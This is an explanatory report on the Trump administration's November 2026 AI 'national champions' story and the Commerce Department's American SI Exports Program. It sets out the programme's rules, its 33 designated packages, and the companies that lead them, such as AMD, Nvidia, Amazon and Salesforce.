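# The companies on the Trump administration's AI "national champions" list of November 2026

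## What was reported and what the government announced

A national champion is a company that a government backs to win business abroad. On Sunday 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would give that title to more than two dozen US companies working in artificial intelligence (AI). The newspaper named five: Nvidia, which designs the chips behind most advanced AI; Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power from their data centres; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

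The next day the US Commerce Department published a list of American AI technology packages. US officials will offer the 33 packages, led by 19 companies, to foreign buyers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. Commerce did not call any of the companies a national champion.

The two lists very probably describe the same scheme, though they do not match exactly. The Journal counted "more than two dozen" firms, whereas Commerce designated packages led by 19 companies.

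### The Journal's story

Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar based the story on interviews with unnamed people familiar with the plans. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be named AI national champions, WSJ reports* (Stan, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web, gives the fullest English account of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would reportedly unveil the list, perhaps within the next week, though the timing could still change. To help US firms win business overseas against Chinese rivals, the programme would bundle American chips, AI models and other products into packages that foreign governments and companies could buy more easily.

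The rivalry with China was already under way. Stan notes that Chinese state media reported in October that Beijing had cleared the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, also names Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, as a competitor that Washington has in mind, in *Адміністрація Трампа надасть NVIDIA статус «національного чемпіона» у сфері ШІ* (2026).

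Lutnick's Commerce Department promotes American technology abroad and also decides which advanced chips may leave the country. InternetUA notes that the department was working on tighter controls to keep advanced processors out of China while preparing the champions plan. News of the plan appeared three days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Journal took the plan as a sign that the administration was pressing ahead with its technology strategy despite the turmoil at the company.

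Five names out of more than two dozen is not much of a list. Retellings in English, Chinese and Ukrainian all give the same five companies and no others, which leaves at least twenty without a name. Nor do the retellings confirm anything, since every one of them goes back to the same article and the same anonymous sources. The news agency Reuters, whose short wire story ran as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*, could not immediately verify the report. (The headline has the number wrong: the text under it has "more than two dozen".)

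### The programme and its terms

What Commerce announced on 16 November was the first result of a programme more than a year old. The main dates are these:

- 23 July 2025: Trump issues executive order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and this one gave Commerce 90 days to set up an export programme, as the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* explains.
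- 21 October 2025: Commerce launches the American AI Exports Program, on the ninetieth day.
- 1 April 2026: The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, starts to accept proposals from groups of companies. The window closes on 30 June.
- 6 July 2026: The agency reports 78 applications, in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).
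- 29 September 2026: Trump signs an order that replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in federal usage.
- 15 November 2026: The Wall Street Journal publishes its story about national champions.
- 16 November 2026: Commerce designates the first 33 packages.
- 30 November 2026: A second application route opens, for groups that form around one specific foreign deal.

The programme centres on the full-stack package, an offer that covers every layer a buyer needs. The Department of Commerce's website for the programme, *AI Consortia*, lists five layers. From bottom to top, they are hardware (data centres, cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking); tools that collect, clean and label data; AI models; security measures that protect models, data and equipment; and applications that put AI to practical use.

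*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes the package led by the business-software company Salesforce, one of the 33. The package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system on US infrastructure, and Informatica handles data governance. The Agentforce platform sits on top, and its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) use both Salesforce's own xGen models and other companies' models.

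A consortium is the company or group of companies that offers one package. It can have any number of members, but one must be the "anchor member", or lead entity, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). This anchor company organises the consortium and answers for it. A partner is a firm named in a package that another company leads. The 33 packages have only 19 anchors because several companies anchor more than one consortium.

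Whether a company is "on the list" can depend on whether it is an anchor or a partner. An anchor is the named lead of a package. A partner may supply something just as important, such as the chips or the model, and still not be counted among the companies Commerce chose as leaders.

Commerce calls its list of designated packages the "menu". The term goes back at least to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, the notice that invited applications in April. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team with a complete package for any interested buyer, and all 33 consortia designated in November are pre-set. US commercial diplomats present the menu to foreign governments and other customers. In the on-demand round, which opened on 30 November, companies form a consortium to win a specific foreign deal and need to supply only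 the layers that deal requires.

Designation is Commerce's decision to admit a package to the programme. It gives a consortium a claim on government help with selling, licensing and financing, but no customer has bought anything at that point, and IANS reports in the Free Press Journal that selection does not award an export contract. A consortium that needs an export licence must still apply for one, though the programme offers priority in processing applications.

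### From "AI" to "SI"

The programme goes by two names because of the order of 29 September. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, according to *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Trump signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, Fox Business, 2026).

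By 2 October, Commerce's web page for the planned national gateway for AI exports was titled *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026), although the caption behind the banner picture still read "National AI Center". The American AI Exports Program also became the American SI Exports Program, and Commerce made the November designations under that name.

Usage outside the department is still inconsistent. Stan used the old name in an article of 16 November and the new one in an article of 19 November, and IANS used both in a single report. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published in Newsweek on 6 December, reported that some government agencies also still said AI.

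In the exports programme's name, "SI", for "superintelligence", means AI. As Giella explains, AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but the programme does not require one. According to its website, it accepts both large general-purpose models and more specialised ones, and the five layers are ordinary commercial technology.

### Whether the two lists are one

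The best evidence that the champions and the designated consortia are the same is that their reported benefits match. 金融界's *特朗普政府拟推出AI“国家冠军”计划* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the Journal's story, lists what a national champion would receive: faster decisions on export licences, government help in foreign markets, and access to federal financing. It cites the website that Commerce had set up for the plan. The exports programme has such a website, which already offered designated consortia the same three benefits in September, two months before the Journal's story. If the Chinese account follows the Journal faithfully, Kubota and Ramkumar based their description of the champions on the exports programme's website.

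The reported history also matches the export programme's. According to 金融界, the government had first announced the plan about a year earlier without saying which companies would take part, which fairly describes the programme's launch in October 2025. InternetUA traces the champions to Trump's July 2025 order on the export of American AI, which created the programme. Both also offer the same product, a bundle of chips, models and other technology for foreign customers who might otherwise buy Chinese products.

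The timing also suggests that the Journal's report was about the Commerce designations. The Journal's sources expected Lutnick to lead an announcement within about a week. Commerce made its designations one day after the report, with a statement from Lutnick. The department could have had a second list of favoured AI exporters ready for the same week, with the same benefits and also led by Lutnick, but that seems unlikely.

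The absence of the term "national champion" from the official announcement is weak evidence that there were two separate lists. Commerce did not use the term, and the text of the programme's website refers only to "designated consortia". The companies seem not to have used it either. Armada (2026), a San Francisco firm that sells AI infrastructure, called itself a "priority team leader" in the headline of a press release on the day of the designations, although it would have had every reason to use the grander title if it had a claim to it. But officials and reporters often use a livelier name for a scheme than the official one, and "national champion" may have been just an informal name for the same designations.

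The difference in numbers is harder to explain. "More than two dozen" means at least 25 companies, but Commerce's list has 19 anchors. The total of 33 is large enough, but it counts packages rather than companies, as IANS noted. The Journal's sources may have meant packages, which were then mistakenly called "firms". They may also have counted some of the partners along with the anchors, or worked from a draft that later changed. Nothing public shows which explanation is right.

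The third reason for doubt is a sentence in The Next Web. On 19 November, three days after the designations, Stan wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "reportedly set to be named" national champions. Taken at face value, this means that the 33 packages were something else. But the sentence reflects Stan's own understanding and is not independent evidence of a second list. It adds no new reporting and links back to Stan's article of 16 November, which had already treated the exports programme as a scheme that Commerce was running alongside the champions plan.

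No separate announcement of champions, which would settle the question, appears in coverage of the week when the Journal's sources expected one. There is less evidence for late November and early December, so a later announcement under that name is still possible.

The Journal's story seems to have been an advance account of the 16 November designations that was right about the scheme and the timing but imprecise about the count. Its five names are therefore a poor guide to who was chosen. Microsoft, one of the five, is an anchor company. But IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the data company Snowflake and Salesforce also lead packages, and none of them appears in retellings of the story.

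## How the packages were chosen

The Journal's story seems to have given no selection criteria, and none of the retellings explains how officials picked the companies. *川普政府擬將輝達等逾20家AI公司列為美國「國家冠軍」* (吳, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, noted that the government had published neither the full list nor the specific criteria.

If the champions are the designated consortia, the criteria for choosing them had been public for seven months. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) made this connection the same day the Journal reported the names, listing them alongside the terms that Commerce had published in April.

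Trump outlined the written rules in executive order 14320 (Federal Register, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025), and the Commerce Department filled in the detail in the International Trade Administration's April 2026 call for proposals. In places Commerce went well beyond the order. Trump wanted applicants to describe how much of their hardware, if any, came from US factories, and Commerce turned this into a 51% standard. Commerce also added a rule on who must own the AI models in a package, which the order doesn't cover.

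### Who may apply

A consortium needs no particular legal form and can have a single member, as OpenAI's package does. A company can join several consortia and play a different role in each.

The anchor company must meet extra conditions. It must be organised under US law and have its main place of business in the United States. A US subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify as an anchor, though it could join a package. The anchor must also affirm that it has experience of selling abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. It cannot be majority-owned by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or by a company or citizen from one.

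Commerce also requires the company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value to be a member. Suppose a package's hardware consists of $60 million in servers from one firm and $40 million in networking equipment from another. The server firm must be a member, but the networking firm can be an ordinary supplier. One member may be the largest supplier in several layers, or in all five, so a single company can offer a full-stack package.

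Applicants have to disclose only part of their supply chain. For hardware, data and applications, they describe what the members and the two largest outside suppliers contribute. Commerce asks about other subcontractors only when it needs the information to calculate how much of the hardware is American.

### The five-layer test

A pre-set consortium must cover all five layers, even if a customer later buys only some of them. Salesforce's package shows how a software company can do this. Stan describes the package by product, not by layer, so the match between products and layers in this table is approximate.

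| Layer | What Commerce counts | Salesforce's package |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | Hyperforce, a cloud system on US infrastructure |
| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | Informatica's data governance |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models |
| 4. Security | Measures that protect models and systems | No product named by Stan |
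| 5. Applications | Tools for a particular sector or task | AI agents on the Agentforce platform |

Salesforce does not make chips, but it can fill the hardware layer because cloud services count as hardware under both the order and the notice. The data layer is also a slightly loose fit, since data governance (control over the quality of data and who may use it) is not quite the same as pipelines and labelling. Commerce announced in April that it would interpret the layers "expansively", so that applicants could propose products that customers can deploy. Salesforce must have described its security measures in the proposal, because Commerce requires every anchor to do so.

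The test is therefore easier to pass than the phrase "full stack" suggests. A company that rents out computing power and sells software that runs on it may already offer most of the layers, but one that makes only chips or only models has to find partners.

### Foreign companies and US content

Foreign companies can join a consortium, but the conditions depend on the layer.

Commerce presumes that a package meets the US-content standard for hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's total value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. Hardware sold under an American brand can fall short, since many US technology companies rely on factories in Asia.

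The 51% figure is softer than it looks. A package that reaches it can still fail, and one that misses it can still succeed. If officials learn that the American share is too low, they may ask the applicant to adjust the hardware. (Another passage of the notice lists the standard among the requirements, with exceptions only case by case, so it is unclear how much room applicants really have.)

The ownership rule for models is stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51% of any entity that holds the intellectual property in a model. A foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can still qualify if a company that passes the ownership test deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. Commerce does not allow this for models from countries of concern, so no consortium can build its package on DeepSeek.

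Data, security and applications have no minimum US ownership requirement, so a Japanese or French company may supply any of them. Companies from countries of concern may not supply them or take part as subcontractors or local partners. Applicants must also disclose any hardware from such companies, which suggests that a Chinese component in a data centre does not automatically disqualify them.

In exceptional cases, Commerce can waive the hardware and model rules for a foreign company if officials conclude that its participation serves the US national interest. The company may then be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its home country. With a waiver, a French developer's model could go into a package for France but not one for Brazil.

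Commerce calls such a foreign company a "National Champion Enterprise". The words "national champion" were therefore in official use in the programme long before the Journal's story, with almost the opposite meaning. All five companies in the story are American, so none of them could be a National Champion Enterprise. The Journal's sources may have taken the phrase from the programme and applied it to the American firms, but it is common enough that they may have arrived at it independently.

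### From proposal to decision

Trump's order required each proposal to cover the five layers, identify target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and run the data centres, list the federal help the applicants wanted, and comply with US export controls. Commerce also required a list of members and their owners, a valuation of the American share of the hardware, and a statement of how the package would serve the national interest. Applicants also had to identify their foreign competitors in each target market. They did not need a buyer, but they could attach letters of intent.

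The process then ran as follows:

1. The anchor company submits the proposal through the programme's website.
2. Commerce checks that the proposal is complete, which should take 14 business days. The National SI Center is the first point of contact.
3. Commerce reviews the substance. It consults the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
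4. The Commerce Secretary decides whether the package is in the national interest. The target is 60 days from the point at which the proposal is complete.
5. Commerce notifies the applicant. A successful package joins the menu, and an unsuccessful applicant may revise its proposal and try again.

The other departments have a right to be consulted, but neither document gives them a vote or a veto.

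Commerce seems to have run late. A complete proposal that arrived on the last day, 30 June, should have had an answer by about 19 September, but the department announced its first 33 designations on 16 November, about eight weeks later. It may have told some applicants earlier, or paused the deadline to ask for more information. Both the order and the notice provided for proposals to be considered on a rolling basis, but the department announced all 33 designations together.

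Officials largely decide for themselves what counts as being in the national interest. They consider whether the proposal complies with the programme's requirements, whether it would advance the aims of Trump's order, what national-security risks it carries, and how good its cybersecurity is. They have no fixed scoring formula and can weigh these considerations differently depending on the package and the target market.

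Commerce also regards the case for a package as stronger where the target market has proven demand, and where American lobbying could sway a buyer choosing between US technology and that of a country of concern. A package for a country considering Huawei would fit this description well, unlike one for a country that would buy American technology anyway.

This preference partly answers a criticism that Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) made in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in June while the application window was still open. They argued that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and not to approve deals that "industry would pursue anyway". But it is only a preference, and Lutnick may designate a package for any foreign market if he finds that this would advance the national interest. The rules do not require an applicant to show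 that its sales depend on government help.

### 33 packages from 78 applications

Commerce had received 78 applications by the deadline, including some from major AI companies and some from small and medium-sized businesses. David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times" the department's internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). That implies an estimate of about 26, so Commerce has already designated more packages than it expected to receive.

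The 33 designated packages are about 42% of the 78 applications. Commerce calls them an initial group and says that more will follow, so it has not necessarily rejected the other 45. Some may still be under review. Others may have been incomplete, or their anchors may have withdrawn them or be revising them to reapply.

The notice sets no cap on the number of designations, and Commerce committed to designating every proposal it found to be in the national interest, so all 78 could in principle succeed. The 42% is the share Commerce had designated by 16 November, and it could rise without any change in the standard.

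The 42% success rate is also for applications, not companies. One anchor can submit several proposals (the 33 packages have 19 anchors), and nobody outside the government knows how many companies submitted the 78 proposals. The success rate for companies could therefore be higher or lower.

Commerce has not named the unsuccessful applicants or given reasons for any refusal. It has published no scores or ranking, and may not have any, since it uses no scoring formula. It is therefore hard to tell whether a well-known company missing from the menu was refused, is still waiting, or never applied.

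### What the rules measure

Commerce describes the packages on its menu as "vetted", but the published rules do not call for US officials to test the technology. A foreign buyer might take the word to mean that officials have tested it and found it good.

Technical quality has little bearing on which packages are chosen. Applicants describe their package in what the notice calls a "concise narrative". They do not have to submit benchmark results, reach a minimum level of performance, or show that their models are better than a Chinese rival's. A mediocre American-owned model can meet the model rule more easily than an excellent foreign-owned one.

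Officials assess safety mainly in terms of security. They look at whether a consortium can protect its models and data, whether its measures fit American standards such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, and who might end up using the technology and for what. The notice does not require tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or whether it behaves reliably when it acts on its own. Officials may weigh "other risk-mitigation considerations", which could include these questions, but there is no public sign of whether they asked them.

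The rules come closest to measuring commercial readiness. The anchor must attest to its international experience, and the proposal must explain who will deliver and support the package. These requirements should discourage companies with nothing to sell. But applicants supply much of this information themselves, and a consortium can join the menu without an interested customer.

Designation is mostly a judgement about origin, ownership, security and foreign policy. It is a reasonable sign that the Commerce Department considers a package American enough and that officials see some advantage in promoting it, but it is poor evidence that the technology is the best available.

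### The on-demand round

Unlike a pre-set consortium, a consortium in the on-demand round need not offer the full stack, but it does need a real export opportunity. *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), from the Chinese newswire 财联社, quotes Commerce as inviting applications for specific export opportunities where foreign demand is already identified. Commerce's April notice covers only pre-set consortia, and the department promised guidance on the on-demand round later.

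A health ministry with its own data centre might want only a model and an application for its hospitals. Two companies could form an on-demand consortium to win that contract. To join the menu as a pre-set consortium, they would also have to cover hardware, data and security. The on-demand round therefore suits specialists, including firms that could not or would not assemble a full package by the June deadline.

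It also makes the objection from Winter-Levy and Tawil harder to answer, because a deal with an identified customer is more likely than a speculative package to go ahead without the government. But if that customer is also talking to a Chinese supplier, American officials could affect the outcome. Much will depend on whether Commerce asks applicants which situation they are in.

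## The 33 packages and the companies that lead them

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, leads 11 of the 33 packages, although no retelling of the Journal's story mentions it. The other 18 anchor companies lead the remaining 22.

The table below lists the 14 of the 19 anchors that news coverage and company announcements identify. Commerce's own list names all 19. The table doesn't give the exact number of packages for most companies, and "At least 1" means that a company leads one package and may lead more. The third column gives the layer closest to each company's main business, though every package has to cover all five layers.

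| Anchor company | Main business | Nearest layer | Packages led |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | Hardware | 11 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Hardware | At least 1 |
| Cisco | Networking equipment | Hardware | At least 1 |
| Dell | Servers, storage and PCs | Hardware | At least 1 |
| HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) | Servers and networking | Hardware | At least 1 |
| Armada | Portable data centres | Hardware | At least 1 |
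| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Hardware | At least 1 |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and business software | Several | At least 1 |
| IBM | Business software, servers and consulting | Several | At least 1 |
| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis | Data | At least 1 |
| OpenAI | AI models and ChatGPT | Models | At least 1 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | Security | At least 1 |
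| ServiceNow | Software for companies' internal services | Applications | At least 1 |
| Salesforce | Software for sales and customer service | Applications | 1 |
| Five other anchors | Missing | Missing | 5 to 9 in total |

### Packages, anchors and firms

Amazon's package shows why the counts differ. Its main partners are Nvidia, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce and the German business-software company SAP. OpenAI also leads a package with no other members. Together, the two packages have two lead companies but include six firms.

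The menu includes more firms than the 19 that lead packages, because some partners lead none. Many partners do lead packages, though, so counting partners adds relatively few firms. Of Amazon's five partners, only SAP doesn't lead a package, which brings the total to at least 20.

There would have to be at least five more partners like SAP to reach the Journal's "more than two dozen" firms. That is quite likely among 33 packages, so the newspaper's sources could have counted anchors and partners together. They are less likely to have counted packages, because few people would describe 33 as "more than two dozen".

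The 18 anchors other than AMD lead 22 packages between them. Each leads at least one, which leaves four extra packages, so at least 14 of these companies lead exactly one and none leads more than five, fewer than half as many as AMD. The extra packages probably belong to two or more companies, since India New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) reports that several businesses lead multiple consortia.

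By the same reasoning, the 14 identified anchors lead between 24 and 28 of the 33 packages. The five missing companies lead the rest.

A company that leads several packages does not necessarily have more to sell than a company that leads one. According to the U.S. government's website for the programme, packages can cover the whole world, a region or a single country. One company could use separate packages to offer much the same technology to different markets, or to combine its products with those of different partners. Another might put everything into one global package.

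The overall success rate of 42% includes AMD, which must have submitted at least 11 of the 78 applications to get its 11 packages. The other applicants submitted at most 67, of which 22 succeeded. Their success rate was about 33% if AMD submitted exactly 11 applications, and higher if it submitted more.

### What kinds of company lead

Seven of the 14 identified anchors are mainly hardware companies under Commerce's definition, which counts cloud services as hardware. Together they lead at least 17 of the 33 packages. AMD leads most of those 17, and the other six companies may lead only one each.

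Only one of the 14, OpenAI, is mainly a model developer. An anchor needs experience of selling abroad, which companies such as IBM, Cisco and Dell have had for decades. A model developer with little experience of installing equipment in foreign data centres can join as a partner and leave that work to an anchor.

The 14 named companies may make the menu look more like a list of famous companies than it is, because reporters tend to name firms their readers know. The other five anchors are probably less familiar, and some could be among the small and medium-sized businesses that applied.

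Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the five companies in the Journal's story, are anchors. The fifth, Anthropic, is not among the 14 identified. The overlap makes it more likely that the champions and the designated consortia belong to the same scheme.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, is the anchor of the company's package. Judging by what the members sell, Amazon would probably provide the data tools and the data centres, which would use Nvidia's chips. OpenAI would supply the models, Palo Alto Networks the security, and Salesforce and SAP the applications.

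Amazon could probably have passed the five-layer test without most of these partners. It designs its own AI chips, develops its own models and sells its own security tools. The rules may have required it to include some of them, because the largest supplier in each layer by value must be a member. The partners also make the package easier to sell. A government that already runs its accounts on SAP's software, for example, might prefer AI that works with that software to a system that replaces it.

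The package also puts Amazon in competition with its own partners. A foreign ministry that wants AI agents from Salesforce could consider either Amazon's package or the one Salesforce leads. It is unclear which one a US diplomat would recommend, though that may depend on what the ministry already has. If it needs computing power as well as software, Amazon is the more obvious place to start.

Microsoft could come closer than almost any other anchor to filling a package with its own products. Its Azure cloud would count as hardware, and it sells data tools, security software and the Copilot assistants. It also develops AI models, although many of its customers use OpenAI's. The IANS report in the Free Press Journal confirms that Microsoft leads a consortium but doesn't list the partners or products. The package could consist entirely of Microsoft products or come from a broad team like Amazon's.

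### Salesforce and Armada

Salesforce confirmed its place on 19 November, three days after Commerce announced the designations. Its package relies heavily on its own technology, including that of Informatica, which handles the data governance and has belonged to Salesforce since 2025.

Hardware is the main exception. Salesforce uses Hyperforce to run its software on public clouds, so another company may own the data centres. If Commerce treats that company as the largest hardware supplier, the company has to be a member of the consortium. Salesforce can fill the hardware layer alone if Commerce instead treats Hyperforce itself as the cloud service.

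Salesforce seems to have governments in mind as customers. Stan reports that the bid is led by Kendall Collins, who runs Missionforce, the company's government cloud business. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries and in all 15 US Cabinet departments. This is good evidence that it can sell to governments and support them afterwards, but weaker evidence about the AI package, because a ministry that uses Salesforce to track enquiries from the public may never have used its AI agents.

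Armada is a much smaller company that builds portable data centres, which customers can place close to where they collect their data, such as at a mine, an oil field or a military base. In its press release, Armada describes itself as "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". "Sovereign" usually means that a customer's data and computers stay under the control of its own country. That could appeal to a government that wants American technology without depending on a distant American cloud.

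Armada probably needs partners more than Salesforce does, because it does not make chips and its main business is neither AI models nor applications for ministries. As the anchor, it would bring together partners' chips, models and applications and deliver them with its data centres. Its place on the menu suggests that a company does not have to be very large to lead a package.

Armada calls itself a "priority team leader", which probably refers to the priority help that every designated consortium can receive from the government. The phrase isn't evidence that Armada ranks above the other anchors.

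### The other hardware and software companies

Cisco, Dell and HPE sell data centre equipment. Their packages should suit customers who want to own their computers instead of renting them from Amazon or Microsoft. All three also sell some software, but they are likely to depend on partners for the most capable models and many of the applications.

IBM is better placed to work alone. It sells servers, data tools and security products, develops the Granite family of AI models, and has a large consulting business that can install all of this for a customer. The programme does not require a company to have the strongest models available, and IBM's are not.

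Snowflake and ServiceNow are in much the same position as Salesforce. Large organisations already use their software, which the two companies run mostly in data centres. Snowflake is strongest in the data layer, since customers use its system to store and analyse their records. ServiceNow's strength is applications, such as software that handles requests to an IT or personnel department. Both have also developed AI models, so they are most likely to need another company for hardware.

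Palo Alto Networks is a more surprising leader, because customers seldom buy an AI system for its security layer. But Commerce gives security considerable weight, and a defence ministry or a bank might want to start with security. Its two known roles, as the leader of one package and a partner in Amazon's, give Palo Alto Networks two ways to reach the same customer.

### Foreign partners and later additions

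SAP is the only foreign company among Amazon's main partners. Because it is German, it could not have led the package, but it can supply data tools or applications.

Other foreign companies contribute as contractors and need not be partners, so a list of partners will understate how much of the technology comes from abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for instance, makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design.

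No additions to the menu have come to light since 16 November. Any new ones would most likely come from the 45 first-round applications that Commerce has not designated. The on-demand round is less likely to lengthen the menu, because it produces no standing packages. If Commerce follows its first-round timetable, it should answer a complete on-demand application filed on 30 November by mid-February 2027, but it seems to have missed its target in the first round.

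## AMD and Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but AMD leads 11 packages on the menu and Nvidia only one.

| | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Packages led | 11 | 1 |
| Partner in other companies' packages | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |
| Share of the 33 packages | 45% | 33% |

The gap is much smaller when partner roles are included. Between them, the two companies appear in at most 26 packages, so at least seven include neither. OpenAI's package is one of these because it has no other members.

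Even those seven may depend on AMD or Nvidia chips. Commerce requires only the largest supplier in each layer to be a member, and that supplier can be a cloud company or server maker that buys its chips from another company. The totals count each company's consortium memberships, so they probably understate how often its chips are in the package.

### AMD's 11 packages

AMD has different partners in each package:

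| Partner | What the partner does | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Develops AI models for businesses (Canada) | 1 |
| Liquid AI | Develops small AI models that need little computing power (US) | 1 |
| OpenAI | Develops AI models and ChatGPT (US) | 1 |
| Dell | Makes servers (US) | 1 |
| HPE | Makes servers and networking equipment (US) | 1 |
| Vultr | Rents out computing power (US) | 1 |
| NTT | Runs telecoms networks and data centres (Japan) | 1 |
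| HUMAIN, in three combinations | Builds data centres and AI products (Saudi Arabia) | 3 |
| A broad alliance | Several lines of business | 1 |

Judging by what its partners sell, AMD is offering its chips in most of the ways a customer might want them. A ministry could buy servers through the package with Dell or HPE, or rent them through Vultr's. NTT and HUMAIN also know their home markets, where an American chip company might struggle to sell to the government on its own.

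Some of these partnerships predate the menu. In July, a Vultr executive described the company's close ties with AMD as a lasting advantage in the cloud business (SiliconANGLE, *Vultr bets on AMD and open stacks to win cloud AI infrastructure*, 2026).

The Saudi business is further along. A joint venture between AMD, HUMAIN and Cisco had its first AMD chips serving customers in Saudi Arabia by early September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The three companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts of capacity from 2027 and to reach as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

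HUMAIN could therefore be AMD's customer as well as its partner. This makes their deal a good test of Winter-Levy and Tawil's complaint that the programme might support deals the industry would do anyway. The first chips were in use more than two months before the designations, so AMD and HUMAIN didn't need one to start. But most of the planned capacity hasn't been built, and help with licences or finance could still affect how quickly they build it.

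Cohere is a less obvious choice, because the programme's ownership rules are strictest for models. Cohere's Canadian headquarters doesn't by itself disqualify its models. If Americans own less than 51% of the company, the package could still use an open-weight Cohere model or another company's models. A waiver would have limited the package to Canada.

### Nvidia's one package

Nvidia put more than 50 technology companies into a single package. A customer seems unlikely to buy from all of them at once, so buyers probably choose a combination, as they would from a catalogue.

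The size of Nvidia's package makes it much less likely that the Journal's "more than two dozen" firms included every partner along with the anchors, because that count would have exceeded 50 from this package alone. The newspaper's sources may have counted only the main partners.

Nvidia's ten partner roles may matter more to it than the package it leads. In Amazon's package, for example, Amazon deals with the customer and Nvidia presumably supplies chips, so Nvidia can gain from a sale without organising the consortium or being responsible for it.

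### What the number of packages measures

The number of packages a company leads mostly reflects how it chose to apply, since one anchor can submit several proposals.

If AMD had put all its partners into one proposal, as Nvidia did, it would lead one package instead of 11, with the same chips and partners. Nvidia could have led more packages than AMD by splitting its 50-odd companies into a dozen smaller groups. Neither change would have required officials to change their opinion of either company.

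With separate proposals, a problem with one partner need not delay the others, and each package can suit a particular kind of customer. One large proposal requires less paperwork and spares Nvidia from choosing among companies that buy its chips.

Commerce designated AMD at least 11 times, which it is unlikely to have done if it had serious doubts about the company. This count is not evidence that officials prefer AMD to Nvidia. Showing a preference would require knowing how many of each company's proposals Commerce rejected or how much help each package gets, and neither figure is public.

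The count is an even less reliable measure of sales, because a package on the menu is only an offer and Nvidia's market position does not depend on it. Governments can also agree on very large sales outside the menu. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce made an agreement with Qatar that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

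### Why the Journal's story centred on Nvidia

AMD had the most packages, but the Journal centred its story on Nvidia because of what had just happened there.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had run it for 33 years, resigned as chief executive on 12 November and also left the board. He had faced reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but Beijing denies that she is a spy. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner with priority access to its chips, and Washington had investigated whether the company helped China obtain restricted US chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

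Nvidia's board had already begun investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Huang, with independent directors leading the work alongside outside lawyers. President Trump said the FBI was investigating too, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026).

Three days after the resignation, the Journal reported that the government was about to give Nvidia special exporter status. This was more newsworthy than AMD's inclusion.

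Within days of Huang's departure, Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). But on 23 November the board reinstated him as chief executive, president and director. Trump had publicly called for this the night before and took credit for it afterwards, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

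No public evidence suggests that the resignation affected Nvidia's designation. Nvidia must have applied by 30 June, while Huang was in charge, and Commerce announced the result on 16 November, when the finance chief, Colette Kress, was running the company. The department may have decided weeks earlier. Anyone at Commerce who found it easier to approve Nvidia without Huang had only a week to do so before he returned.

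### The case against Nvidia's inclusion

The public dispute is about Huang, Megaspeed and chip sales to China, and most of it relates only indirectly to the menu. Few people have argued about the designation itself.

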